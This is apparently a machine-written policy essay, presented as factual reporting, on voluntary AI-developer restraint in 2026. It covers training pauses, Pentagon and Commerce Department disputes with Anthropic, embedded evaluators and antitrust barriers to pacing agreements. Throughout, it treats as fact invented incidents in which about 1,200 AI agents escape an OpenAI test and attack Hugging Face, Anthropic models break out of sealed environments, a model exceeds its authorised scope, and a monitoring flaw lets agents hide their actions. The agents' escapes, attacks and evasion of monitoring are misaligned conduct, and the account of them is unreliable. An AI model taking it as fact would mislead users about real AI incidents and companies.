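| Anthropic (summer) | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks |
| Meta (by September) | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |

According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test in July and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then slowed much of its development, including work on Astra, its next flagship model. The delay to Astra was short. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run.

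Later in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company saying that weaknesses let the agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause had a definite purpose, but OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough.

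OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has to worry about lawsuits and losing customers.

Eleven days is about a twentieth of a seven-month lead over China, but more than a third of a one-month lead over a domestic rival. Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, nearly as long as a four-week compulsory test, which weakens the claim that a delay of that size would be ruinous. The comparison is imperfect because the August pause covered only some training, and because OpenAI could choose when to stop, whereas a legal wait would apply to every new model.

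The cancelled release may have cost more. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it presumably lost the revenue from an upgrade rather than from its main product. Still, it acted on its own test results instead of waiting for customers to find the problem.

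Anthropic announced its suspensions on 31 August. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how the company's models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. Halting outside evaluations is an odd sacrifice, because those evaluations are themselves a safety measure. The halt makes another escape during a test less likely, but outsiders also learn less about the models for a while.

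Both companies cut back during the same summer, each after its own accidents. Even without an agreement, this limited how much either could gain from the other's caution.

### The contract Anthropic lost

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began before any of these accidents. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the military. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

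When negotiations failed in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label more often applied to foreign adversaries. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the Defense Department made the designation formal in early March. Defence contractors must now certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in military work.

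The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that one law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) focuses on adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the other (41 U.S.C. § 4713) covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the designation under the narrower law was unlawful. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

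On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the broader law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

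The ruling means that a limit a developer builds into its model and openly describes can count as a security risk under this law, however good the reason for it. The exclusion applies only to Defense Department work, so other agencies can still buy Claude. But a developer that depends on military customers now has a reason not to set such limits.

Anthropic could bear the direct loss of a $200 million contract. Its valuation exceeded $900 billion four months after the exclusion, so investors were evidently not very worried about the loss. The indirect loss could be larger if some contractors dropped Claude altogether to avoid running separate systems for military and civilian work. Anthropic may also have gained some goodwill among staff and customers who disliked the Pentagon's terms. Still, it refused without an accident having pushed it to do so, and it accepted that a rival with fewer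 objections could take the work.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June the roles reversed, and the government wanted Anthropic to restrict models that the company wanted to sell. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

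On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon and had to disable both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

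Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers he cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence if foreign military intelligence services might otherwise obtain a product.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a more specific reason. It says the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested the technique and found that many weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order did little to slow attackers and took a useful tool away from defenders. But Anthropic was assessing its own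 product, and the government had not published its evidence. By Anthropic's account, federal researchers at CAISI later agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

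On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after shutting it off. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports what Anthropic agreed to do, according to Lutnick:

- look for and deal with security risks in the models;
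- work with the government on standards for future releases;
- report malicious activity.

Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models and significant computing power for testing. It added a safeguard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic negotiated these seemingly voluntary commitments while the government was deciding whether the company could sell its best models.

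The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI complied. Altman did not mind extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Anthropic still bore the heavier burden, since it had to withdraw a product three days after releasing it, while OpenAI could plan a limited launch.

Two days before the order, Amodei published an essay alongside Anthropic's proposal for a law on testing frontier models. After the order, Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process "grounded in technical facts". Lutnick gave no finding and no end date, but an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would include both. A developer could reasonably prefer the bill to another letter like Lutnick's, even if the bill let officials stop its models more often. The June suspension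 helps explain why a company might want regulation, but it is not evidence of voluntary restraint, because Anthropic was obeying an order.

### Proposals to slow down together

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed that developers share the cost of caution. Employees of AI companies had issued a letter with a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July. As Holland & Knight summarise his essay, Amodei was worried that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors faster than safety research could keep up. He also thought the Hugging Face break-in had shown existing safeguards to be inadequate. He wanted to slow development without halting it, in three steps:

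1. Developers let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access much like an employee's.
2. Developers coordinate on how fast to advance.
3. Countries cooperate on the same problem.

Anthropic committed to step 1 on its own, which it could do because evaluators do not slow a company much. Steps 2 and 3 depend on other people. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

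Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*). Three days after the essay, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can hold back a model alone, though probably for less time than if its rivals waited too. An agreement without Meta would also be harder for the other companies, because they would lose some customers to Meta.

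#### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models just before they went on sale. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only its developer is using it, and the danger depends partly on how well the developer monitors it. To check the monitoring, an evaluator has to see the monitoring system as well as the model.

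The arrangements so far give evaluators very different amounts of freedom:

| Evaluator and company | Access | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (July to August) | One researcher from each for three weeks, accompanied on site | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it |
| Accenture at Anthropic (from September) | Comparable to an employee's | Reporting standards not yet settled when announced |
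| METR at Anthropic (from October) | "Employee-like", for a team | METR publishes its results |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (from November) | Six people for four months, with limits on what they can see | Public reports, including an account of those limits |

METR and Redwood, two nonprofits, published the first results on 22 October. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got only a summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The review was still useful because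 it found flaws that OpenAI then had to fix. But it took place before Altman's pledge, so it is not evidence that he kept the pledge.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes better terms than METR and Redwood had, particularly Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, approved of the assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Judging by Apollo's terms, that seems right, though OpenAI could still widen the access after the pilot.

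Anthropic's choice of Accenture has a different weakness. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs. METR is more independent than Accenture, so its reports will be a more convincing check on Anthropic.

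Letting evaluators in carries some risk, since they might take secrets to a rival. But it is far less damaging to a developer than a long pause would be, which helps explain why companies were willing to take this step first.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee on safety, and independent outside auditors or evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

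The accord demands less than Amodei's first step because it doesn't require outside auditors to have anything like an employee's access. Meta could therefore sign it without accepting a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Because everyone signed the accord, a weaker promise, it may have been easier for OpenAI to do less than it had said it would.

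### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade, is an obstacle to Amodei's second step. A court could treat a pacing agreement between competitors as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A developer may pause on its own for any reason, but it takes a legal risk if it pauses because its rivals have agreed to do the same.

A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to protect public safety. Loupia points to a 2021 case in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement between AI developers would also involve competitors limiting technical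 development together, though the developers could fairly say that theirs would protect the public, whereas the carmakers held back a technology that would have done so.

By 21 September, nine days after the essay, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI) and Google faced a lawsuit claiming that they had coordinated a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers (ABC15, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The case may well fail, since publicly praising a proposal is not obviously the same as agreeing to carry it out. But a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the loss, so company lawyers are likely to advise caution.

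AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

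Kanter is probably right about most safety work, because companies that warn each other about a security flaw are not limiting what they sell. But an agreement not to train a larger model until next spring would limit what they sell, and Amodei wants to discuss that kind of agreement.

Ferguson's objection is also incomplete. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, smaller ones would normally benefit because they could use the time to catch up. The agreement would protect the leaders only if regulation also held back the smaller companies, or if the leaders used their meetings to coordinate prices or spending.

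Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* discusses several ways to give companies more certainty, and Holland & Knight add an existing law on joint research:

| Remedy | What it could do | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review of a particular plan | Tell companies whether the department intends to sue | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Guidance modelled on a 2014 statement about cybersecurity | Reassure companies that share technical warnings | Does not clearly cover the pace of development or release dates |
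| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Reduce the legal risk of joint research | Gives a pacing agreement only partial protection |
| A new exemption passed by Congress | Permit an agreement to slow down | Could permit too much, and Congress would have to pass it |

Stanley Woodward, the current head of the antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory that has a concern. Such a meeting is a sensible place to start, but the department's assurances would not bind private plaintiffs.

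Restraint may also require companies to share information that antitrust lawyers tell them to keep to themselves. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes cheating more tempting, so developers would need to reveal something about how fast they are advancing. But competitors are supposed to keep information such as their output and strategic plans secret from each other. An independent evaluator could reduce this conflict by checking each company's progress and reporting only whether it had stayed within the limit.

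Even with a full exemption, a firm could still profit by breaking the agreement, as in the earlier two-firm example. An evaluator could detect the breach, but somebody would still have to punish it. A law imposing the same pause on every developer would provide a penalty, and companies would not be conspiring by obeying it. American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby for a law together, so developers that want everyone to slow down already have a legal way to pursue it, though they would have to persuade Congress.

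### How far restraint went without a law

The events of 2026 could be read as evidence that developers will make real sacrifices voluntarily or, more sceptically, that they will do so only briefly, after something has gone wrong and while their rivals are also held back.

OpenAI's two training pauses mostly fit the sceptic's description, since each followed an incident and ended within weeks. It is less clear that they depended on what rivals did. Anthropic cut back over the summer because of its own accidents, and nobody has shown that OpenAI was waiting for that.

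Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was more impressive, because OpenAI gave up a planned product launch after a failed test. But it did so only days after the September incident, when another escape would have been especially damaging. After the summer's accidents, OpenAI may have been cautious because carelessness looked worse for its business. If so, it would become less cautious as customers and legislators forgot about the accidents, or as it grew more confident in its fixes.

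Anthropic's refusal to change its military limits fits the optimist's view better. The company held out for months, with no recent accident to prompt it and no assurance that other developers would set the same limits. But it gave up a customer rather than development time, so it did not let a rival's models get ahead of its own. Even if Anthropic would refuse the same contract again, it might not stop training for six months while OpenAI continued.

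The pause on general releases that Anthropic announced in November could become a better test. If it lasts for months while competitors sell more capable models, it will be hard to explain the pause as a short repair after an accident. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept developers focused on safety at its own expense after its safeguards satisfied its lawyers and customers, because it would then be paying mainly to protect other people.
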